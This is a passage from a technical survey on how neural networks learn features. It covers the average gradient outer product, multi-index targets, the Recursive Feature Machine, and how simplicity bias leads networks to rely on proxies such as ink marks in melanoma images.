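Almost every example is the point (1, 1, 0, 0). With probability p = 0.00001, an example instead has each input drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. For a million steps, the researchers trained a network with ten hidden neurons and φ(t) = t², which can represent the target exactly. Afterwards, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for the theorem's matrix. They also prove that, for any exponent chosen in advance, suitable settings make the similarity between WᵀW and that power of the AGOP arbitrarily close to zero.

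The target's gradient, (τx₂, τx₁, x₄, x₃), explains the result. At the common point it equals (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The slopes along x₃ and x₄ are zero there because each of these inputs affects the target only when the other is nonzero. On the rare examples these slopes are large, but the average multiplies their squares by p. For the target itself, x₁ and x₂ together have 96% of the AGOP's total and x₃ and x₄ have 4%, even though the term τx₁x₂ never exceeds 0.08 and x₃x₄ can reach 4.

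The weights give the opposite ranking. Weight decay keeps them as small as the task allows, and a term with a coefficient of 0.02 needs much smaller weights than a term with a coefficient of 1. The network cannot drop the large term without making large errors on the rare examples. Those errors also enter the theorem's matrix, which is why it gives the same ranking as the weights.

The AGOP here is barely affected by a dependence that matters only on rare examples. If all the examples came from the random draw, x₃ and x₄ would account for more than 99.9% of the total in the AGOP of the same target. An inspector who had only the common examples would have no reason to look at those two inputs, and a change in the data after deployment could make them decisive. Inspecting the weights would have exposed a warning sign in this case, so it can be useful to compute WᵀW alongside the AGOP and investigate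 any large disagreement.

### Good fits and matching gradients

Tansley and colleagues prove that a match between the network's AGOP and that of the target function is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good fit, so a match does not show that the network has learned the right rule.

Matching the target function's average gradient outer product (AGOP) isn't sufficient to make a network accurate, because adding a constant to a function leaves its gradients unchanged. A network that computes the target plus 100 has the same AGOP as the target but is wrong by 100 on every input. Reversing the sign of the output also leaves the AGOP unchanged, so a classifier that mislabels every melanoma and every benign mole can have the same AGOP as a perfect one.

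To show that it isn't necessary, they use the target (1/n)cos(n²x₁) + x₂ and a model that computes only x₂. The model's error is never more than 1/n, but the wave it omits has slopes of up to n. When n is 100, the error is at most 0.01, but the target's AGOP has an entry of about 5,000 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, while the model's AGOP has 0 and 1. As n grows, the error and the cosine similarity between the two matrices both go to zero.

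In most applications, nobody knows the target's AGOP. Networks are trained to detect melanoma, for example, because dermatologists can't write down a formula for it.

### Partial alignment in recent experiments

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) compared weights and gradients in networks trained on artificial targets. Each target depended on only a few input directions, so the correct subspace was known. In long training runs, 83–90% of the AGOP's total lay in this subspace, but only 29–50% of the total squared weight did. If WᵀW were proportional to the AGOP, the two shares would be equal.

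In these networks, the gradients can concentrate in the correct subspace even when the weights do not. The output was a fixed multiple of the sum of the hidden neurons' activations, so the gradient at an input was the same multiple of the sum of the active neurons' weights. Weight components outside the correct subspace can point in opposite directions and cancel in that sum, but they still add to the total squared weight because squares are never negative.

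Kumar did not test other exponents, and a square root might account for much of the gap. Suppose eight correct directions share 87% of the AGOP equally and 42 others share the remaining 13% equally. In the square root of this matrix, the correct directions have only 53% of the total, close to the upper end of the range measured for the weights. The training method also matters. Kumar used a version of the Muon optimizer whose step length did not depend on the size of the gradient. By Kumar's formulas, with eight correct directions and 50 hidden neurons, only about 16% of each step's squared length would fall in the correct subspace under ideal conditions. The weights might concentrate more under a different optimizer.

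*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) studies a weaker condition than the ansatz, namely that the AGOP and WᵀW share a full set of eigenvectors. They do exactly when their product is the same in either order. The difference between the two products, called the *commutator*, therefore measures misalignment without assuming an exponent or any other relation between the eigenvalues.

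Nyström trained networks with four hidden layers from 20 different starting points. Misalignment here is a normalized, squared measure of the commutator, from 0 for perfect alignment to at most 1. While the loss fell from 10% to 0.1% of its initial value, the average misalignment rose from 0.013 to 0.020 at the first layer and stayed near 0.03 at the other hidden layers. The square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, so the alignment was substantial but incomplete, and it did not improve as the loss fell. Networks trained on measurements of concrete strength and building energy use gave similar values at the second layer. Wider networks were better aligned at that layer, where misalignment fell from 0.056 with 16 neurons per layer to 0.017 with 64.

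Nyström also points out that a network's function does not determine its alignment, since rescaling the weights on either side of a neuron can leave every output unchanged. In the network for [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, making the weight into the neuron that reads x₁ ten times larger and its output weight ten times smaller changes WᵀW from the identity to diag(100, 1). This matrix alone would suggest that x₁ had 99% of the influence, although the two inputs matter equally. The AGOP with respect to the inputs doesn't change, because it depends only on the function and the data.

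### What the shortcut argument needs

Most of the argument about shortcuts does not involve the weights. Premise 2, that averaged gradients recover the directions that matter, concerns only the trained function. An inspector who can run the network on suitable inputs and differentiate its output can compute the AGOP directly, whether or not the weights resemble it. Even if the ansatz failed in every layer of a melanoma classifier, the eigenvalue of an ink direction would be the same. The lipstick experiment did not depend on the ansatz either, since the gradients pointed to the eyes and replacing the eyes confirmed that the network relied on them. The example with rare inputs does threaten premise 2, but the problem is that the average includes too few informative examples, which would be true even if the weights had followed the AGOP perfectly.

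The ansatz matters when an inspector has the weights but no suitable inputs, because WᵀW would then have to stand in for the AGOP. Even without the ansatz, the weights can rule out some directions. Every gradient has the form Wᵀs, so a direction that the first layer sends to zero cannot affect the output on any input, including inputs that nobody has collected. A first layer with 1,024 neurons sends at least 26,624 independent directions of a small photograph to zero. But if the weights started out random, a meaningful direction, such as a more violet corner, will almost never be exactly among them. The weights alone also cannot establish that the network uses the directions that the first layer does pass on, because later layers may ignore them, as with the idle neuron, or their effects may cancel, as they could in Kumar's networks.

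The argument also uses the ansatz to explain why the output should depend on few directions (premise 1) and why a simple proxy should be among them (premise 3). Radhakrishnan and colleagues reason that changing a simple feature that predicts the label well will change a network's output more than changing other features, so training that amplifies sensitive directions will reinforce that feature. This reasoning assumes that sensitivity causes amplification. A high correlation at the end of training is consistent with this, but it would also appear if another process, such as weight decay acting on a nearly fitted network, shaped both matrices. The Recursive Feature Machine, which reweights its inputs by the AGOP at every round, shows that a model can learn features by amplifying sensitive directions, but not that ordinary training does this. Premises 1 and 3 therefore need support from results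 about how training changes a network.

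## Why training finds a few directions

The best-developed explanation for premise 1 comes from theorems about small networks trained on artificial target functions. Researchers choose a function that depends on only a few directions in its input, then work out how many examples the network needs to find those directions.

### Functions of a few directions

A *multi-index function* has many inputs, but its value depends only on a few linear combinations of them:

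f(x) = g(Lx).

Here L is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where r is much smaller than d, and g can be any function of r numbers. If r is 1, f is a *single-index function*. The toy function (x₁ + x₂)² is single-index, with g(t) = t², while the rule −x₁x₂ needs two directions. If L has no superfluous rows, its rows span exactly the used subspace. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) reviews the methods for finding this subspace from examples.

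Knowing the subspace greatly reduces the data needed. A polynomial of degree 4 in 1,000 variables has about 42 billion coefficients, but one in two variables has only 15, and specifying the two directions takes only about 2,000 numbers. Bruna and Hsu note that a number of examples proportional to dr is enough in principle to find the directions, but the method that achieves this has to compare too many candidate subspaces to be run in practice. That leaves the question of how ordinary training finds the directions in a reasonable time.

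### What one gradient step does

Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x),

where w_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j. Suppose that the weights start out random but that the neurons' contributions cancel, so the output is zero everywhere. For the squared error (f(x) − y)², the gradient with respect to w_j is then

−2a_j E[y φ′(w_j·x) x],

where E is the average over the data and φ′ is the slope of φ. Training moves w_j against this gradient, toward or away from an average of the inputs weighted by their labels.

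If φ′ is roughly constant, that average is a multiple of E[yx]. When the inputs are independent and Gaussian, Stein's lemma implies that E[yx] equals the target's average gradient. Härdle and Stoker used this average gradient to find the weights of a single-index function. For a multi-index target, every gradient lies in the used subspace, so the average does too. The first step therefore pushes all the neurons along the same useful direction.

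*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proves a precise version of this for networks in which the numbers of inputs, neurons and examples grow in proportion. The first gradient is close to a matrix of rank one, so it pushes every neuron along nearly the same line, which is correlated with the linear part of the target. With short steps, the features improve, but a predictor built on them still can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. If the step is long enough that the total change in the weights is comparable in size to the starting weights, the predictor can beat that function for some targets.

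The average gradient of x₁x₂ is zero, so this push vanishes for a product. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, examine the next term. They subtract the linear part from the labels and let φ replace negative numbers with zero. The gradient for w_j is then approximately

−2a_j Hw_j / √(2π),

where H, the average *Hessian*, is the table of the target's average second derivatives. For y = x₁x₂, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one, which equals 1, so Hw = (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0). Damian and colleagues set the weight decay in the first step so that it erases the starting weights. Each neuron's new weights are then a multiple of (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0) plus a small error. If there were 1,000 inputs, the neurons would now almost ignore 998 of them, and the rest of training would only have to fit a function of two variables.

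The useful part of the gradient is small, so separating it from sampling noise takes about d² examples. In total, the method needs about d²r + drᵖ examples for a polynomial of degree p, whereas a kernel method, which uses a fixed measure of similarity, needs about dᵖ. With d = 1,000 inputs, r = 2 directions and degree p = 4, that is about two million examples compared with a trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Damian and colleagues tested the difference with 10 inputs and a fourth-degree polynomial of one of them. The network reached almost zero error, while two models with fixed features fitted only the quadratic part, which accounted for half of the target's variance. Even d² examples are more than necessary. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) shows that networks can come close to the minimum number of examples that any method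 would need.

A network can also reuse the directions it has learned. Once the first layer has found the subspace, retraining only the second layer on a different polynomial of the same directions takes about rᵖ examples, regardless of the number of inputs. If one of those directions carried a proxy, the proxy would transfer to the new task.

The training procedure in these proofs is artificial. Damian and colleagues train the first layer for one step, redraw the neurons' constant terms, and then train only the second layer. Bruna and Hsu report that most proofs separate the layers in a similar way. They name one notable exception, Glasgow's 2023 proof that ordinary training of both layers learns the product of two ±1 inputs from a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

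### Directions found early and late

The Hessian misses some directions. For y = x₁x₂x₃, the mixed second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, which averages to zero, and the same is true of the other pairs. H is therefore zero, and the first step gives almost no information about the directions y depends on.

For single-index targets, the *information exponent* measures how hard the direction is to find. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the target is g(u·x), where u has length 1. Any reasonable g is a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight. It is 1 for a steadily rising curve, 2 for z², and 3 for z³ − 3z.

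A high exponent delays learning because a random starting direction barely overlaps with u. The overlap m is typically about 1/√d, or 0.03 with 1,000 inputs. If the exponent is ℓ, the slope that draws the weights toward u is at first proportional to mˡ⁻¹, a factor of 1 when ℓ = 1 but only about 0.001 when ℓ = 3. With a high exponent, training therefore makes little progress until the overlap has grown, and then it accelerates. According to Bruna and Hsu, *one-pass* training, which uses each example once, needs about d examples when ℓ is 1, d log d when ℓ is 2, and dˡ⁻¹ when ℓ is larger. With 1,000 inputs, raising the exponent from 1 to 3 increases the requirement from roughly a thousand examples to a million.

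When a target depends on several directions, finding one can make the next easier to find. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) characterizes the targets of ±1 inputs that one-pass training can learn in about d steps. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) generalizes this with a quantity called the *leap*. For ±1 inputs, the target can be written as a sum of products of inputs. If the products are put in order, each one introduces some number of new inputs. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the ordering that makes the largest as small as possible.

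Compare two targets that use the same four inputs:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, and x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The sum is a "staircase" with leap 1, because each product adds one input to those before it. The label is correlated with x₁ alone, so the network finds x₁ first. Once its neurons respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a clear signal for x₂, and the later terms do the same for the remaining inputs, one at a time. The single product has leap 4, because the network has to find all four inputs together. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that learning a function with leap k takes about dᵏ⁻¹ steps, or about d steps when k is 1. With 1,000 inputs, the staircase would then take about a thousand steps and the product about a billion. Adding only the term x₁x₂ to the product would lower its leap to 2 and the number of steps to about a thousand.

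They prove a version of this for a class of Gaussian targets, again with the layers trained separately. They also trained both layers of a 300-neuron network together, on 100 inputs and the target

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄.

The error fell in separate drops, with long plateaus between them, as the network learned one group of inputs after another. The last group, which requires a leap of 5, needed on the order of d⁴ steps.

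A network whose training stops on a plateau uses fewer directions than its target does. In practice, training may never find a direction that requires a large leap. By the same formula, a leap of 4 among the 27,648 numbers in a small photograph would take about 21 trillion steps. Pixels are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a network might use only a few easily found directions even when the correct rule needs more.

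A proxy can be one of the directions that training finds easily. In the task studied by LaBonte and Muthukumar, x₃ is correlated with the label by itself, while x₁ and x₂ are informative only as a product. The results above suggest that training will find x₃ first, which would be an instance of simplicity bias. They do not prove this, because they assume independent inputs, and a proxy is correlated with the intended feature.

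A direction that is hard for training to find can still be easy to detect once the network has learned it. For z³ − 3z, the average slope and the average second derivative are both zero, but the average squared slope is 18, so the AGOP of a network that has learned this function would show the direction clearly.

### Reused examples and deeper networks

Ordinary training goes through its data many times, which can make hidden directions easier to find. A step on the example (x, y) changes the neuron's weighted sum for x by an amount that depends on y. If training reuses the example, the new gradient contains a nonlinear function of y, so the step can pick up a correlation between the inputs and, for instance, y². For the target y = z³ − 3z, the square contains the term 18(z² − 1), which lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2. Bruna and Hsu define the *generative exponent* as the lowest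 information exponent that any transformation of the label can give. They describe several proofs that networks trained on reused data need only about d examples when the generative exponent is at most 2.

The number of examples a network needs also depends on the training method. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the step size helps determine which of the two exponents governs this number. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that using the whole dataset at every step can reduce the number of examples needed for single-index targets. For standard one-pass training, *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound set by the original information exponent, and also considers deep networks. The target alone is therefore not enough to predict which directions a network will miss.

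Transforming the label doesn't help when it has only two values, such as melanoma and benign, because every function of such a label is linear. Reusing examples may still help in other ways. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that it lowers the number of distinct examples needed for a leap of k from about dᵏ⁻¹ to dᵏᐟ², or to about d if that is larger.

Most of this theory concerns networks with a single hidden layer. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) calls them "limited idealizations" of modern networks and proposes a target built in stages, each a single-index function at a different scale, which might suit images or text. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that deep networks can learn certain hierarchical targets with any number of levels, and *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) studies what depth contributes when gradient descent learns such targets.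 A hierarchical target may depend on few directions of an intermediate layer but very many directions of the input. A response to ink anywhere in a photograph would be an example. These results are therefore closer to the version of premise 1 that a shortcut detector needs.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

The *Recursive Feature Machine* (RFM) finds directions without training any weights by gradient descent. It starts from a *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two examples, such as

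K_M(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/b),

where b is a positive constant and the matrix M determines how much a difference in each direction counts. As Mallinar and colleagues set it out, the algorithm has these steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Compute the similarities between all pairs of training examples, and find the coefficients c₁, …, c_n for which f(x) = c₁K_M(x, x⁽¹⁾) + … + c_nK_M(x, x⁽ⁿ⁾) fits the labels. This takes one system of linear equations.
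3. Compute the AGOP of f on the training examples.
4. Replace M with a power of the AGOP, often its square root.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a model has two inputs and the first fit has the AGOP diag(4, 1). Taking the square root gives M = diag(2, 1), so a difference in the first input now adds twice as much to the squared distance as an equal difference in the second. The next fit can vary more easily along the first input, which tends to increase that input's share of the AGOP again. Bruna and Hsu trace the idea to a 2001 statistical method that used a rough estimate of the same matrix to smooth the data more heavily in directions that seemed irrelevant.

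The proofs are most complete for linear predictors. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) studies problems such as filling in the missing entries of a large table whose rows are all mixtures of a few patterns. In each round, the algorithm finds the smallest linear predictor that fits the known entries exactly, then multiplies the inputs by the AGOP raised to a power α.

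The effect is easiest to see in ordinary regression with many weights, only a few of which should be nonzero. With α = ¼, the penalty for giving a weight the value z is z² divided by the weight's previous absolute value. The penalty is z² if the weight was previously 1, but 100z² if it was 0.01. Small weights are therefore penalized more heavily and shrink further, while large ones remain. If the weights stop changing, the penalty on each equals its absolute value, which is the penalty statisticians commonly use to get solutions with few nonzero weights. Larger values of α favor such solutions more strongly.

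For tables, the same process acts on whole patterns instead of single weights. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy prove that the points where the algorithm can stop are exactly the critical points of a problem that penalizes the strengths of the patterns while fitting the known entries. They show that, for a range of α, the algorithm is equivalent to iteratively reweighted least squares, an older algorithm, so the older convergence proofs apply. A critical point may not be the best solution, and exact recovery requires suitable measurements. For nonlinear targets, *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the AGOP of a kernel predictor can recover the few directions on which a multi-index target depends.

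Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the method on *sparse parities*, where the label says whether the product of a few ± inputs is positive. There were 50 inputs, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered. The researchers ran the usual RFM and a variant whose update comes from the Features at Convergence Theorem, for five rounds each:

| Relevant inputs | Possible products of that many inputs | Training examples |
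|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 500 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 50,000 |

Both versions learned the task, and their matrices were concentrated on the relevant inputs, even though candidate products always outnumbered examples. With four relevant inputs and only 25,000 examples, the variant went through a sudden transition like those seen in networks. The researchers chose the sample sizes, so the results don't show the smallest number of examples that would work.

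On ordinary data, learning the directions made less difference. Over 120 tabular datasets, the average accuracy was 85.10% for the usual RFM and 83.71% for the same kind of kernel with no feature learning. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) found that RFM did significantly worse than networks at arithmetic tasks when the labels were noisy, some kinds of example were much rarer than others, or the numbers were encoded in a complicated way. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap. Datasets with a shortcut usually have a small minority group, so RFM's success on balanced data is weak evidence about what a network would learn from such datasets.

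### Many directions in modular arithmetic

Modular addition is the clearest case of organized features that do not lie in a few directions. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFM to compute (a + b) mod 61, the remainder when a + b is divided by 61. The input has 122 numbers, all zero except for a 1 that marks a and another that marks b. RFM fitted the training pairs perfectly in every round. On new pairs, its accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%.

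The matrix M it learned consists of four 61-by-61 blocks. These blocks are *circulant*, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place (or, in some tasks, in the opposite direction). Networks trained on the same tasks also learned matrices with this structure. Mallinar and colleagues emphasize that the features are "in fact, not low-rank", so many directions are important.

The task does not force this. If the 61 inputs for a have weights 0 to 60, and the 61 inputs for b have the same weights, then the weighted sum of all 122 inputs is a + b, which determines the answer. A single direction would therefore be enough, but the function g applied to this sum would have to change abruptly from each whole number to the next. Neither RFM nor the networks found that solution. Training may not find a one-direction rule even when one exists, which is a direct problem for premise 1.

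The experiment is also relevant to premise 4, that someone can recognize what the matrix contains. The matrix learned for multiplication looks disordered, and its circulant blocks appear only after its rows and columns are reordered by discrete logarithms. An inspector who did not know how multiplication works in modular arithmetic would probably not think of reordering them this way. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also found that their two versions of RFM learned different circulant matrices for addition from the same training pairs, and both got every test pair right.

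### Fixed features and superposition

Some networks fit their data while their features hardly change. If a network is very wide, starts with large weights and is trained in small steps, tiny changes in many weights can add up to a large change in the output. In this *lazy regime*, the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity, and its first layer stays close to its random initial weights.

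A lazy network can still use only a small subspace. A kernel predictor with enough data can approximate a function of two directions, and its AGOP would then be concentrated on them. But lazy training loses the data savings of feature learning, and we no longer have the same reason to expect it to discard the other directions. There is some evidence that practical networks are not lazy. Damian and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the kernel version of a deep network lost more than 20% in test accuracy compared with the network itself.

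Another complication is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two activations can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. If only one feature is present at a time, measuring the activations along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along the other two gives −½. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the false readings, so later layers can recover all three features exactly. Many more features can fit in higher dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, a fact that Damian and colleagues use.

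If the output is the sum of the three readings and the features are equally common, the AGOP of this layer is half the identity matrix. Its two eigenvalues are equal, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors do not identify the three features. If the output uses only one of the features, that feature's direction is the top eigenvector. Superposition is therefore harmless when the output relies on a single proxy, but when the output uses many overlapping features, the subspace it uses may be hard to interpret even if it is small.

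### The evidence from large networks

The theorems assume that the target has a small, fixed number of directions, r, which is premise 1's claim about real tasks. They usually also assume independent Gaussian or ±1 inputs. The theory is incomplete even for small r. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) notes that rigorous results for general targets with more than one direction "remain scarce".

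For large modern networks, most of the evidence is indirect. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy point to work showing that the weight matrices of deep networks often have low rank, and that engineers use this to adapt language models efficiently. But a low-rank change to the weights does not by itself make the output depend on only a few directions. Bruna and Hsu say only that researchers have "hypothesized" that large networks encode a small set of features in their intermediate layers. The more direct measurements come from small models. RFM's top directions for recognizing smiles emphasized the eyes and mouth. Kumar's networks also responded mostly to a few directions, but their targets were designed to be low-dimensional.

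Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for one output on a narrow task, such as a melanoma score, than for everything a large model does. A language model scores tens of thousands of possible next words in every kind of text, and there is little reason to expect the same few directions to be enough for all of them.

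## Why training prefers simple proxies

According to premise 3, a simple and predictive proxy in the training data will be among the few directions that the network uses. The main reason to expect this is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce networks that rely on simple features. Researchers first studied this bias to explain why a network with enough weights to memorize random labels usually finds a simple rule that also works on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that the bias can also make a network ignore better features.

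"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. If the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 on some coordinate and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five separate bands, the boundary needs four. The paper tests which features a network uses by replacing each example's value on a coordinate with another example's. In one test, the data had one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones, each sufficient by itself. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 249 others had no effect on how well it separated the classes.

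Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was less reliable than the complex ones. In another dataset, the simple coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex one allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100%, but networks trained with it relied on it entirely and stayed at about 95%. Shah and colleagues proposed that the spurious features in real data are simple, which would explain why networks so often rely on them. They chose which feature would be simple in their experiments, so the results don't test this hypothesis.

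### A definition by projection

Nobody can easily count the straight pieces needed for a feature of a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proposed a definition that one can test on a trained network. It uses a *projection* P, a matrix that keeps the part of an input lying in some subspace and drops the rest. If P⊥ is the projection that keeps exactly what P drops, then x = Px + P⊥x. A model f has low-dimensional simplicity bias if some P meets three conditions:

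1. P keeps only k dimensions, where k is much smaller than the number of inputs d.
2. For any two examples x and x′, f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x).
3. A separate model trained only on P⊥x classifies accurately.

Under condition 2, if the kept part of one picture is combined with the discarded part of another, the model should respond as it did to the first picture. Together with condition 1, this is close to having a small used subspace, although it concerns only inputs that can be assembled from the data.

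Condition 3 makes this a bias rather than just a fact about the task. The toy function (x₁ + x₂)² depends on one direction, but a model that computes it neglects nothing useful. The definition does not mention the designers' intentions, so a melanoma network that used the lesion and ignored the ink would meet all three conditions if ink alone predicted the diagnosis well.

### When one coordinate takes over

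Morwani and colleagues prove that this bias occurs in the *independent features model*, in which the coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate is at least γ for every positive example and at most −γ for every negative one, so a single threshold on it separates the classes. No single threshold on any other coordinate does, because each of these coordinates is 0 for some negative examples, −1 for some positive examples and +1 for others. At least one of them still determines the label.

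The theorem concerns an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in the regime where its features change. If γ is at least 1 and training converges under some technical conditions, the final network is, up to a constant factor,

f(x) = [γx₁ + 1]₊ − [1 − γx₁]₊.

The trained network depends only on x₁, however many other coordinates there are. The proof starts from an earlier result that such training converges to the network with the largest margin for the size of its weights. The *margin* of an example is the output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. In the hardest case, the other coordinates are +1 or −1 at random on positive examples. A weight on one of them then raises a neuron's sum as often as it lowers it, while a weight on x₁ helps every time. The bend in φ makes the other coordinates somewhat useful, but not enough to make up for this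 difference.

Two of the assumptions are hard for a real proxy to meet. Ink and the lesion's appearance would have to be independent among melanomas and among benign moles, which is false if doctors mark the moles that look worst. The proxy would also have to separate the classes perfectly, which leaves no minority group.

### Swapping parts of pictures

To test the definition on photographs, Morwani and colleagues used a ResNet-50, an image network trained on the ImageNet collection, to turn each picture into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on those numbers and used the leading directions of its first-layer weights as P. Imagenette contains ten classes of ImageNet pictures, and its two-class version contains one fish class and one dog breed. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching land or water backgrounds.

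| Dataset | Dimensions kept | Accuracy on intact examples | Accuracy after swapping the discarded part | Match with the label of the discarded part | Accuracy of a second model trained on the discarded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class Imagenette | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |

On Waterbirds, three dimensions out of 2,048 almost entirely determined the network's answers, although the other 2,045 contained enough information to classify nearly as well. This is more direct evidence for premise 1 than low-rank weights are, because it measures the network's answers. But the "≈" in condition 2 is loose, because swapping the other 2,045 dimensions changed the scores by 25% to 34% of their size, even though most answers stayed the same.

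The test supports premise 3 less, because it does not identify what the three dimensions represent. The Waterbirds accuracy also weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, so a rule based on the background would score well too.

In the lazy regime, where the first layer hardly changes, its weights stayed high-rank. The researchers still found small projections by searching for directions that preserved the network's answers. Examining the weights alone would not have revealed these projections. Six dimensions were enough on Waterbirds, where swapping the rest lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 89.7%. In networks with more hidden layers, the rank of the weights also fell during training, but less in the early layers.

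The second models in the table come from *OrthoP*, which removes the directions the first model uses and trains again on what is left. In the independent features model, the second model provably uses none of the first one's features. On Waterbirds, the mistakes shared by two ordinarily trained models made up 97% of the smaller set of mistakes, compared with 85% for a model and its OrthoP successor. The overlap is still large, so different directions may carry related information. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar method, which repeats training while keeping each update away from the leading directions of earlier networks. This method found more varied features in a case of extreme simplicity bias. Both methods can produce alternatives to a shortcut, but someone still has to decide which alternative is the intended feature.

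### How the proxy gets ahead in the XOR task

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training from beginning to end on data that can include a minority group. In their task, the label y is −x₁x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two signs, and the proxy x₃ equals the label except in the minority group, which makes up a share λ of the examples. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the average of aφ(w·x) over its neurons. The weights start small and random, both layers train together, and every step uses fresh examples. Glasgow proved that, without a proxy, this kind of training learns XOR from roughly d examples.

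In the very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on x₃, called w₃, comes to have the same sign as its output weight a. While the network's output is close to zero, all examples count equally in the gradient. A neuron is active on about half of them, and the average of y times x₃ is 1 − 2λ, so with step size η each step changes w₃ by about

ηa(½ − λ).

w₃ rises if a is positive and falls if a is negative. A weight that started with the opposite sign from a soon crosses zero because it is much smaller than a in magnitude.

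In the next phase, the proxy grows exponentially because a and w₃ each make the other grow faster. If a and w₃ are about equal in size, with λ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, both grow by about 2.5% per step and double roughly every 29 steps.

The weights for the true rule can also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 100 when d = 10,000. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is correlated with the label, so a neuron can detect their product only through the bend in φ, and the rest of its weighted sum is rarely close enough to zero for that. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals x₃ on almost every input.

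At that point w₃ is much larger than all the neuron's other weights combined. The network's gradient is an average of the active neurons' weights, each multiplied by a, so it points almost exactly along x₃. The proxy would therefore be the AGOP's top direction, as premise 3 requires.

### How a large margin starves the true rule

The last phase takes up most of training. The proxy gives majority examples a margin of about m and minority examples a margin of about −m. Under the logistic loss, which LaBonte and Muthukumar use, an example with margin m has an influence on the gradient proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), so majority examples lose nearly all their influence as their margin grows.

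Increasing w₃ helps the majority and hurts the minority, so the net push on it is proportional to

(1 − λ)/(1 + eᵐ) − λ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

This is zero when m = log((1 − λ)/λ). With λ = 0.01, the proxy stops growing at a margin of about 4.6. At that margin, each majority example has 1% of the largest possible influence and each minority example has 99%. The two groups' effects cancel because there are 99 times as many majority examples.

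Learning the true rule would help both groups, so their contributions add up instead. At the same margin, the sum is 2λ(1 − λ), where λ is the minority share, compared with ½ at the start of training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the ratio of the two, 4λ(1 − λ), for a network in which one part has already fitted the proxy. With a minority share of 1%, the push toward the true rule is about 4% of what it would be without the proxy. Removing some majority examples would raise λ, so the proxy would reduce this push less.

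The proxy also interferes with learning the true rule inside each neuron. A neuron can learn XOR only when its sum is near zero, where the activation function bends, and a large weight on x₃ keeps the sum away from zero.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the proxy still dominates after a number of training steps that would be enough to learn XOR alone. With high probability over the random starting weights and examples, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as d grows. The result is stronger than earlier ones because it covers the ordinary training of both layers. But it applies only at that point in training, and does not rule out that the network would learn XOR if training continued.

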